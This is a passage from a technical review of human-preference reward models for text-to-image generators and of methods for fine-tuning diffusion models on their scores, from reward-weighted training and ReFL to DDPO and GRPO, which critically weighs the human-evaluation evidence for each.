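For ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2, the figures not in bold come from tests with new raters, but also with different prompts, generators and instructions, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show how much tastes differ. PickScore's accuracy falls from 70.5% on its own data to 61.6% on the ImageReward data, but two ImageReward raters agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. HPS v2 reaches 65.7% on the same data, so it predicted these new raters' choices about as well as another ImageReward rater would have.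 HPSv3's results on the older datasets are harder to interpret because its training data also included older datasets.

Accuracy on the ImageReward data has barely changed since 2023, despite much larger networks and more training pairs. Disagreement among raters probably explains much of this, since it could cap any model's accuracy at somewhere between 65% and 78%.

PickScore's 2.5-point lead over people on Pick-a-Pic is also too small to firmly support the word "superhuman". The test set has only 500 pairs, so sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about 2 points. HPS v2's accuracy of 83.3% is between the rate at which two raters agreed (78.1%) and the rate at which one rater matched the average ranking (85.0%). HPDv3 has no directly comparable human figure.

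Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of new raters in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*. They trained a vision-language model on 16% of the HPD v2 pairs and tested it on Rapidata votes about images from newer generators, so the raters and the generators were both new. Their model writes out its reasoning before choosing an image. During training, it earned extra reward when an unmodified copy of the original model also favoured the right image, given the images, the prompt and the reasoning but not the final answer.

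Accuracy was 76% with the extra reward and 72% without it on 5,139 pairs that each had at least 20 votes and a clear majority. Preferences learned from a few dozen contractors in 2023 therefore carried over fairly well to a large public sample. However, the test was easier because it left out pairs on which people's tastes divide.

### Ranking whole generators

Developers also rank generators by averaging a reward model's scores over many images. Xu and colleagues ran an early test of this method in 2023, using 100 user-written prompts and six generators that each made ten images per prompt. They judged the images themselves, picking each generator's best image for each prompt and then ranking the six picks.

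ImageReward's average scores ranked the generators in the same order as the judges did, from Openjourney first to CogView2 last (a rank correlation of 1.00). The standard metric, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), had a correlation of 0.09. FID compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompts.

This is weak evidence about what other people prefer. The judges had a stake in the result, and their account of the test doesn't mention hiding the generators' names. The contrast with FID is also exaggerated, because Xu and colleagues computed FID on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while the judges and ImageReward used the users' prompts. On COCO captions, ImageReward's correlation with the human ranking was 0.77, which is still far better than FID's but no longer perfect. One of the six places was also easy to predict,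 since CogView2 won 74 comparisons and every other generator won at least 340.

Kirstain and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using COCO captions throughout. Friends and colleagues of the research team ranked images from nine systems: three generators, each at three settings of guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Win rates based on PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with win rates based on the human rankings. For FID the correlation was −0.900, so the systems people liked less tended to get better FID scores. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that strong guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people enjoy, but less like ordinary photographs.

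They also compared 45 combinations of generator and guidance setting using about 14,000 choices by the application's users. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.79 for PickScore and 0.49 for ImageReward, far below the perfect match on six generators.

A reward model can also improve results without fine-tuning, by selecting among finished images. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 test prompts, varying the starting noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to some of the prompts. The researchers' friends and colleagues preferred the image selected by PickScore to one made from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time, and to the image selected by CLIP 71.3% of the time. These people had not written the prompts, so the result is some evidence that PickScore can predict the preferences of people other than the application's users.

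### Why reward models age

HPS v2's accuracy falls from 83.3% on HPD v2 to 65.3% on HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators, and PickScore's falls from 79.8% to 65.6%. *DiT-Reward* (2026), which describes a reward model built on a diffusion network, treats HPDv3 as the most important benchmark for this reason.

Gambashidze and colleagues found one way that a reward model can become outdated. They trained a model to reproduce the scores in the ImageReward data, which contains only images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. The model then gave the maximum score to most images from modern generators, because nearly all of them were excellent compared with its training images, and its choices between them were close to random.

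Telling good recent images apart seems to require a stronger network as well as recent training examples. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP in the same way as HPSv3, it reached only 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below the older HPS v2. Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% with 2 billion parameters and 76.9% with 7 billion.

Fine-tuning a generator creates a further mismatch, because its images move away from those the reward model was trained on. *HPSv3++* found that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores among images made for the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning depends on these differences, so if they shrink, errors in the scores can more easily change which images the training favours.

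HPSv3++ tries to correct both problems in two stages. The first stage trains on the new HPDv3++ pairs while protecting what the model learned from HPDv3. At each step, the program computes the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, for a batch of new pairs ($g_{\text{new}}$) and for a batch of old pairs ($g_{\text{old}}$). If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the new gradient:

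$$g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

In the second stage, the score also depends on the generator's capability, which a small added network estimates from the images, and on how far fine-tuning has progressed, which the developer supplies. Both values adjust the scoring layers, so the same image can receive different scores early and late in fine-tuning. Besides labelled pairs, this stage uses about 54,000 groups of unlabelled images from generators of different strengths and from different points in fine-tuning. The loss favours a wider spread of scores within each group, especially for stronger generators and later steps, but includes limits to keep the scores from becoming extreme.

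The standard deviation of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67 during fine-tuning, which *HPSv3++* presents as a sign that the model can still tell good images from bad. This is poor evidence, because doubling every score would double the spread without changing any rankings. The images also become more alike as fine-tuning proceeds, so an accurate model might reasonably give them closer scores. When the developers kept the images fixed and changed only the progress value, the scores still spread out further. In that test, the standard deviation for images from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, rose from 1.24 to 1.60.

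Accuracy is better evidence, and HPSv3++ reached 86.7% on HPDv3, nearly 10 points above HPSv3. It reached only 76.5% after the first training stage, so the whole gain came from the second, which added few human labels. The second stage also trained the model to rank images from different generators. Many HPDv3 pairs come from different generators, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the stronger generator instead of judging the images.

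Recognising generators can't be the full explanation, though, because accuracy on prompt faithfulness rose from 79.8% to 88.1% in the second stage on the HPDv3++ test set, where every image comes from Qwen-Image. Filtering the test labels probably inflated both figures.

HPSv3++ has mixed results on other people's ratings. It is slightly less accurate than HPSv3 on the ImageReward data and Pick-a-Pic, but 5.5 points more accurate on GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of human votes. *RubricRM* (2026) reports that some GenAI-Bench items have the wrong images or incorrect labels, so small differences on that benchmark deserve little weight.

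*HPSv3++* also reports a test in which 12 people compared images from two copies of Qwen-Image, one fine-tuned with each reward model. For each of 100 prompts, they chose the image that matched the prompt better and had better overall quality. The copy trained with HPSv3++ won 77.5% of comparisons. It is unclear from the test's description whether these people had rated training images or knew which model made which picture. The result also depends on fairly aggressive fine-tuning, since the developers found the visual differences less obvious with gentler settings.

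### What preference training can erase

A reward model can be accurate on preference pairs without being able to check an image against its prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* by giving reward models one image with two captions, only one of which was correct. Using the same image for both captions meant that its beauty couldn't decide the answer. On a test of where objects are, such as whether one is above another, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 were right between 50% and 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

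HPSv3 scored 85.9% on the same test, but the vision-language model Su and colleagues compared it with scored 97.0% without any preference training. Across all their tests, HPSv3 averaged 76.5% and the comparison model averaged 89.4%. Su and colleagues identify the comparison model as Qwen2.5-VL, while Ma and colleagues say HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL, so the exact size of the loss from preference training is uncertain. The loss looks real, because Su and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained another vision-language model on the ImageReward pairs. Updating fewer weights preserved a little more of the original ability but made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting preferences.

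The likely cause is the way preference pairs are built. The two images usually differ in style, sharpness and correctness all at once, and a model can often pick the winner from appearance alone. Su and colleagues therefore added about 37,000 pairs with one image and two captions to the ImageReward training data. If a score is the sum of a part that depends only on the image, $a(x)$, and a part that depends on how well caption $c$ fits, $b(x,c)$, the gap between the two captions is

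$$\left[a(x) + b(x,c_1)\right] - \left[a(x) + b(x,c_2)\right] = b(x,c_1) - b(x,c_2)$$

Attractiveness cancels out, and the model can lower its loss only by checking the caption.

The resulting model predicted 66.3% of human choices on the ImageReward data, about as many as HPSv3, and kept much more of its ability to match captions to images. Su and colleagues then used it to choose the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell. On GenEval, which automatically checks whether images show the requested objects, colours, positions and counts, 78.1% of the chosen images were correct, compared with 75.7% for the next best reward model. No people judged these images, so the result shows that they followed the prompts more closely but doesn't show whether people would prefer them overall.

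### How people and model judges weigh an image

A general-purpose multimodal language model, which takes both images and text, can compare two pictures without preference training. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) compares such models with people and with fine-tuned reward models. More than 40 AI researchers rated pairs of images from 14 open generators, with one person per pair. They used a five-point scale for overall quality and six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public test set.

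PickScore's judgements of overall quality had a correlation of 0.50 with people's, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.40 each for HPS v2 and ImageReward. The old reward models thus performed about as well as much larger language models from 2024. The best model's Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so Parthasarathy and colleagues' statement that both kinds of model "align well with humans" is generous. When college students rated some of the same pairs, their kappa with the AI researchers was between 0.34 and 0.70, depending on the attribute.

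The language models also combined the attributes differently from people. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude's overall ratings did correlate strongly with the presence of objects. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were only weakly related to one another, whereas people who marked an image down for anatomy, for example, tended to mark it down for artifacts too. The reward models give only one score, so the study couldn't show how they weigh these attributes.

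The models' clearest weakness was judging anatomy. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered human figures with normal or impossible joint positions and asked which were correct. A human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time and GPT-4o 51.6%, where guessing would score 50%. The language models tended to reject normal but active poses, such as a person running or kicking a ball. A smaller model trained specifically for the task reached only 57.6%.

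Newer reward models predict people's overall choices better. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasons. It beats every open, score-only reward model it was compared with and comes close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results measure agreement on which image is better overall, so such a model could still miss a twisted arm that most people would notice.

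## Fine-tuning on weighted images and through the reward gradient

A reward model scores images, so developers need a way to use its scores to change the generator. The simplest is ordinary training on generated images, with more weight given to those that score higher. Because the reward model is a neural network, a program can also calculate how small changes to an image would alter its score, and use this to adjust the generator more directly. Researchers published both methods for text-to-image models in 2023.

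### Training on images weighted by their reward

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to get Stable Diffusion 1.5 to show the right number of objects, in the right colour and against the right background. They combined 25 objects with nine colours, six numbers and eight backgrounds to make 2,774 prompts, such as "Two green dogs on the table", and generated 27,528 images. Two labellers saw three images at a time and marked each one good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt. They marked 46.5% good and 48.5% bad, and skipped the rest. They marked 70.4% of the images for colour prompts good, but only 34.4% of those for counting prompts.

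The reward model takes CLIP's numbers for the image and the prompt and outputs a score $r$ between 0 and 1. Its main loss is the squared difference between $r$ and the label, where good is 1 and bad is 0. Lee and colleagues added a second task, prompt classification. For each good image $x$, a program writes altered versions of the prompt, changing "red dog" to "blue dog" or "green dog", for example. The reward model scores the image with every version, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

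$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r(x,z_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{r(x,z_j)/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is one version of the prompt, and $T$, set to 2, controls how sharply the probabilities respond to the scores. Training raises the probability of the original prompt. The altered prompts need no human labels, and like Su and colleagues' pairs of one image with two captions, they make the model compare the words with the image. The extra task improved the reward model's predictions of people's choices, which were about 80% accurate on prompts about new objects.

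Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator with the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[-r(x,z)\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right]$$

where $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ is the probability that the generator produces image $x$ for prompt $z$. The first term, the reward-weighted likelihood, is ordinary training on generated images with each image's contribution multiplied by its reward. For a diffusion model, this means multiplying the usual denoising loss by the reward. The second term continues the original training, using 625,000 captioned web images that an aesthetics model had selected.

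On its own, the first term is lowest when the generator makes each image with probability proportional to its original probability times $r$. If a third of the base model's images are correct, and the reward model gives correct images 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model would be correct 82% of the time. It would still make some wrong images because a low reward reduces an image's influence but doesn't push the generator away from it.

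### What nine raters preferred

The human test used 120 prompts, half of them about objects missing from the labelled data, such as tigers and roses. Raters saw two anonymous sets of four images, one from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model. They chose the better set or declared a tie, once for prompt faithfulness and once for fidelity (image quality). Nine people judged each pair of sets. Only two people had labelled the training images, so at least seven of the nine raters had not.

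The fine-tuned model won at least seven of the nine votes on faithfulness in half of the queries. On fidelity, the base model won at least seven votes in 15% of queries and the fine-tuned model in 10%. This drop in fidelity is less certain than the gain in faithfulness. On prompts about familiar objects, raters on average preferred the fine-tuned model's fidelity slightly more often than the base model's, but the results varied widely. Lee and colleagues did notice oversaturated colours, duplicated objects and less variety in some of the fine-tuned model's images.

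Fidelity would probably have fallen much further without the additional training data. Lee and colleagues measured this with FID, on which lower is better.

| Model | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With about 16,000 unlabelled generated images added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| With real images added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

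The reward model scored the unlabelled images, so they required no more human work. Adding them raised the average reward and kept the generator from overfitting a small set of images. Adding real images then brought FID closer to its original value without lowering the reward. Kirstain and colleagues found that FID is a poor guide to which generator people prefer, but the samples from the model trained only on labelled images also looked worse.

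### Picking the best images without fine-tuning

The same reward model could improve results without any change to the generator. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the base model and kept the four with the highest scores. Compared with four random images from the same model, the selected set won at least seven votes on faithfulness in 46% of queries, close to the fine-tuned model's 50%. Selecting images this way did not reduce fidelity.

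This approach, called best-of-$n$ selection, works well when some of the base model's images match the prompt. If a third of them do, a batch of 16 contains about five correct images, and the reward model only has to select four of them.

Raters also compared the two approaches directly, and fine-tuning had a small advantage in faithfulness but a larger disadvantage in fidelity. On faithfulness, the fine-tuned model won by at least seven votes in 20% of queries and the selected images did so in 10%. On fidelity, the figures were 3% and 20%. However, selection requires generating four images for every one kept, each time it is used, while fine-tuning is done only once.

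Reward weighting did worse when Xu and colleagues tried it on more varied prompts. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, all using ImageReward as the reward model, and had people rank the results for 466 user-written prompts. The reward-weighted model won only 39.5% of comparisons with the base model. Xu and colleagues suggest that even the best generated images for difficult prompts may be poor, and that weights between 0 and 1 never fully remove the influence of bad images.

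Repeatedly training on selected images was worse still. One method generated ten images per prompt and fine-tuned on the best. Its win rate against the base model was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues tested their own implementations of rival methods, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the steady decline suggests overfitting.

### Sending the reward's gradient into one late step

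Xu and colleagues' own method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), uses the gradient of the reward model's score. The gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel to raise the score, which the score alone does not provide. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can carry this gradient through the image decoder to the generator's weights. Reinforcement learning with policy gradients needs only the scores.

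ReFL repeats these steps, here with 40 denoising steps per image:

1. Train briefly on real captioned images with the usual denoising loss.
2. Take a prompt, start from random noise and pick one of the last ten or so denoising steps at random.
3. Denoise up to that step without storing the information needed for backpropagation.
4. Run the network once more, now storing that information, and use its noise estimate to jump straight to a finished image.
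5. Score the image with the reward model and backpropagate through this single run of the network to update its weights.

If the half-finished image is $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, a mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, the jump in step 4 is

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Jumping straight to a predicted image is accurate only when little noise remains. Xu and colleagues scored these predictions throughout the denoising process and found that all of them scored low up to step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. Feedback from an earlier step would therefore be based on a blurry prediction. They picked the step at random because training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results.

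In the human test, ReFL won 58.8% of comparisons with the base model on the 466 user prompts and 58.5% on 90 deliberately difficult prompts. As in Xu and colleagues' test of six generators, the researchers apparently judged the images themselves, so the results are weak evidence about other people's preferences. They don't say whether the judges knew which method made each image or how many votes each image received.

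Selection again beat fine-tuning in a separate human comparison. The best of 64 base-model images, as chosen by ImageReward, won 73.3% of comparisons with an ordinary base-model image, while a single image from the ReFL model won 58.4%. However, generating 64 images for each request would take too much computation for most uses.

### Backpropagating through more of the process

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which completes all 50 denoising steps and scores the final image. In its full form, DRaFT backpropagates through every step. This would normally need enormous memory, because backpropagation uses the intermediate results from every layer at every step.

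Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, described a similar method, AlignProp, and gave figures for the memory. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion with one image at a time takes about 20 GB. Backpropagating through 50 steps would take about 1 TB, far more than a single GPU has. Both teams used the same two techniques to reduce it:

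- **Low-rank adapters (LoRA).** The original weights $W$ stay fixed, and training changes only two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that a layer computes $Wx + BAx$. AlignProp trains about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million, which halves the memory to about 500 GB.
- **Gradient checkpointing.** The program stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the others when it needs them. This reduces AlignProp's memory to 15 GB but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

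Long chains also make the gradient unstable, because backpropagation multiplies it by a new factor at each step. If every step enlarged it by 20%, 50 steps would make it about 9,000 times larger. Clark and colleagues found that gradients did grow sharply with the number of steps, and that limiting their size helped only partly. They therefore tried backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps, using HPS v2 as the reward model.

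| Method | HPS v2 score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Base model (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

DRaFT-LV also uses only the last step. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image twice and has the network remove it each time. The combined gradient is less noisy, and training is about twice as fast for roughly 10% more computation per update. Only the last step supplies a gradient, but the whole image changes because the same network runs at every step.

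Clark and colleagues fine-tuned successfully by passing the reward gradient through only the last denoising step, which contradicts Xu and colleagues' report that this was unstable. Clark and colleagues trained adapters instead of the full network, which may have helped, but they did not test this.

AlignProp's results suggest the opposite. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that backpropagating through all 50 steps made the model collapse within two passes through the training prompts, so that it produced the same image for every prompt. They prevented this by choosing a random number of steps, from 0 to 50, for each update. The random version reached an average HPS v2 reward of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for ten steps and 2.91 for one. These scores appear to be on a scale ten times larger than Clark and colleagues'. If so, Clark and colleagues' one-step version would have scored about 3.5 on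 AlignProp's scale. AlignProp's one-step version may have needed more training, so its low score doesn't show that backpropagating through more steps is better.

Higher rewards don't show that people like the images more. When Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train on PickScore instead of HPS v2, the HPS v2 score rose only from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPS v2 directly. Much of the gain from training on HPS v2 was therefore specific to that reward model. They also saw models collapse into making very similar images, or add detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Scaling down the adapters after training reduced the overfitting. They report no human test, so DRaFT's original results don't show whether people prefer its images.

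Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a human evaluation on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw images from two models for the same prompt and chose the one with better quality or the one more consistent with the text. Each task received 500 responses.

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for quality | Preferred for prompt faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 79.2% | 65.6% |
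| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 82.4% | 63.6% |

The reward model, HPS v2, was trained on judgments from Wu and colleagues' contractors, so the workers in this test were almost certainly outside evaluators. This makes the test better evidence than Xu and colleagues' own comparison. However, its description omits the number of prompts, the number of votes per image pair, and whether workers could see the models' names. If the 500 responses covered only a few prompts, the percentages would be much less precise than they look. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) lists the paper reporting the test as withdrawn and absorbed into a later paper on video.

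### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and modify these methods, now mostly on larger flow-matching generators. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video, describes ReFL as a way to avoid the complexity of reinforcement learning. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats ReFL, DRaFT-LV and two newer methods, DRTune and LeapAlign, as variants of one design. DRTune sends the gradient into several widely spaced steps but blocks it from passing between them. LeapAlign replaces the long denoising path with two large jumps and lets the gradient pass from one to the other.

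Wang and colleagues' method, FlowBP, first generates an image normally and saves every intermediate state, then reruns the network at only a few of those states to calculate gradients. Memory use depends on how many states it reruns, and the gradient passes through at most one link between steps, so it can't grow exponentially. FlowBP beat the older gradient methods on most automatic measures for three generators, including FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein.

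A human evaluation gives reason to doubt such measures. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, all using HPS v2.1 as the reward model. Their evaluation team had ten trained annotators and three experts. For each of 500 prompts from the HPD benchmark, five annotators rated the images on a four-level scale from "fail" to "excellent". From the study's description, the annotators do not appear to be the contractors who supplied the ratings for HPS v2.

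| Model | HPS v2.1 score | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base model | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| SRPO, Shen and colleagues' method | 0.289 | 29.4% |

ReFL and DRaFT-LV raised the reward, but people rated their images excellent slightly less often than the base model's. SRPO left the reward unchanged, but people rated its images far more favorably.

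SRPO differs from ReFL in two ways. First, it adds known noise to a finished image, then recovers the image using mostly that known noise and only a small contribution from the network. The recovered image stays clear even at early steps, so SRPO can train on them. Second, it scores each image twice, once with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. This largely cancels out any fixed bias in the reward model, such as one toward reddish images.

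The comparison somewhat favours SRPO, because Shen and colleagues steered it towards realism and fine texture, and the annotators rated realism and detail among other qualities. They also implemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV themselves. Even so, excellent ratings rose nearly sixfold while the reward did not rise, which is strong evidence that HPS v2.1 did not capture much of what these annotators valued.

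Other methods based on ReFL try to limit the damage from over-training. *ImageReFL* (2025) found that ReFL makes a generator's images for the same prompt too similar. To counter this, it uses the base model for the early steps, which set the composition, and a fine-tuned model for the later ones. In a study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, its images beat ReFL's on diversity and prompt faithfulness. They also won on visual appeal, except when the base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, users have to keep two sets of weights.

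*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) applies ReFL with a reward model that scores the compressed grid directly, without decoding it into pixels. In its experiments, the plain version's reward kept rising after the images' HPSv3 scores began to fall. The modified version, SURE-REFL, gives less weight to images whose scores are uncertain and trained for longer before the same problem appeared.

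## Reinforcement learning on sampled images

ReFL and DRaFT work only if a program can calculate how each pixel affects the reward, which some useful rewards don't allow. For example, an object detector that counts giraffes returns a whole number, and a spelling check on a painted sign returns a count of wrong letters. Neither number shows how to change the pixels to improve the reward, but reinforcement learning needs only the score. The generator makes images, a program scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely.

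Two teams published reinforcement learning methods for text-to-image models in May 2023. Newer versions appeared two years later. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" since mid-2025, with uses in video, speech and 3D objects as well as images.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

To make a good image more likely, an algorithm needs the image's current probability, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with DDPO, a method that treats each denoising step as a separate decision.

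At each step, the network receives the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the half-finished image $x_t$. The decision is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the program scores the finished image $x_0$. The probability of a single decision is easy to compute, because the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve whose centre $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and whose spread $\sigma_t$ is fixed:

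$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

DDPO changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

which is called a policy gradient. Here $\hat r$ is the image's reward after subtracting the average for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation, so it is positive for better-than-average images and negative for worse ones. At each step, the sampled $x_{t-1}$ was a little off-centre by chance. If the finished image was good, the update moves the centre towards the sampled point, and if it was bad, the update moves the centre away. Reward weighting has no such push away from bad images.

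Most of those random displacements had nothing to do with how good the image was, so a single image says little, and DDPO needs many of them. It generates 256 images per round and uses them for four updates. After the first update, the images come from a slightly outdated version of the generator. DDPO corrects for this by multiplying each step's contribution by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

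which compares how likely the new and old versions are to make the same decision. It also stops rewarding changes that take the ratio outside a narrow range, here 0.9999 to 1.0001. This technique, called clipping, keeps any one batch from changing the generator too much.

### What DDPO improved

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards. Two measured the image's file size after compression, one favouring small files and the other large ones. The third was the score from an aesthetics model trained on 176,000 human ratings. The fourth measured how closely a description of the image, written by the vision-language model LLaVA, matched the prompt.

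DDPO beat repeated reward weighting on the file-size and aesthetic rewards. Part of its advantage could have come from training on more recently generated images, since reward weighting collected 10,000 images per round. But when Black and colleagues tried reward weighting with smaller, more frequent batches, DDPO still did better.

The generator removed backgrounds and smoothed the rest of the picture when it was rewarded for small files. When the reward was the aesthetics model's score, it replaced realistic animals with artistic drawings. Training on 45 kinds of animal also raised the aesthetic score for other animals and, to a lesser degree, for everyday objects.

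The base model never succeeded on some training prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because every image would have failed. Training on many prompts together helped, because what the generator learned from a bear on a bike carried over to the dolphin.

Black and colleagues report no human test, so these results show only that DDPO raises the scores it trains on. They took their example images from the last version of each model before it visibly deteriorated. Prabhudesai and colleagues' later human test compared DDPO only with AlignProp, so it doesn't show whether people prefer DDPO's images to the base model's.

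### DPOK and the cost of leaving the base model

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, used the same series of decisions but charged the generator for moving away from the base model. DPOK maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, r(x_0,c) - \beta\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the reward and of the penalty. Both versions draw each step from a bell curve with the same spread, so each divergence is simply $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2$, the squared distance between the two centres on a suitable scale. Fan and colleagues used the sum in place of the exact divergence between the finished images.

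In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward model. They trained a separate model for each of four short prompts, describing a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, a park with four wolves, and a dog on the moon. For comparison, they trained other models by reward weighting with its own version of the penalty, using the same number of images.

Human raters then compared the two kinds of fine-tuned model. They saw two anonymous sets of four images made from the same starting noise, and chose which set matched the prompt better and which had better image quality. Eight people judged each pair of sets. There were 160 images per model, or 40 pairs if each image appeared once. On average, raters preferred DPOK on both questions, although Fan and colleagues give the rates only in a chart.

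The ratings for ImageReward came from an annotation company's workers, who probably weren't the raters in this test, though this isn't stated in the test description. The result is also narrow because the test used the training prompts and the raters never compared DPOK with the base model. It shows that DPOK was the better of two ways to fine-tune, but not that fine-tuning helped.

Fan and colleagues also trained single models on larger sets of prompts and evaluated them only with reward models. With 183 prompts from the DrawBench collection, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while a separate aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. For this multi-prompt training, they added a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished image. Subtracting the prediction from the actual reward makes the updates less noisy. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding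 the network raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

### Comparing images made for the same prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first used on language models, does without the extra network. It makes a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and measures each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the relative score, usually called the advantage. Suppose a reward model gives four images scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives relative scores of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the decisions that produced the last two images more likely and those that produced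 the first two less likely, with the strongest push for the lowest- and highest-scoring images.

Scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 would give the same relative scores. The method therefore updates the generator just as strongly when the four images are almost equally good, even though their order may mostly reflect error in the reward model. It also rewards the best image in a bad group. If all four images show the wrong number of wolves, the highest-scoring one still gets a relative score of 1.34.

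The update combines the relative score with the clipped ratio used in DDPO. For each image and step, training maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the permitted range. For the image with a relative score of 1.34, raising the probability of a decision helps only until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. Beyond that, the expression stops growing.

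*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every step in generating an image receives the same relative score. An early step that places five wolves correctly gets the same credit as a late step that smears their fur. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* calls this problem severe for images, where the reward often arrives only at the end.

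### Flow-GRPO

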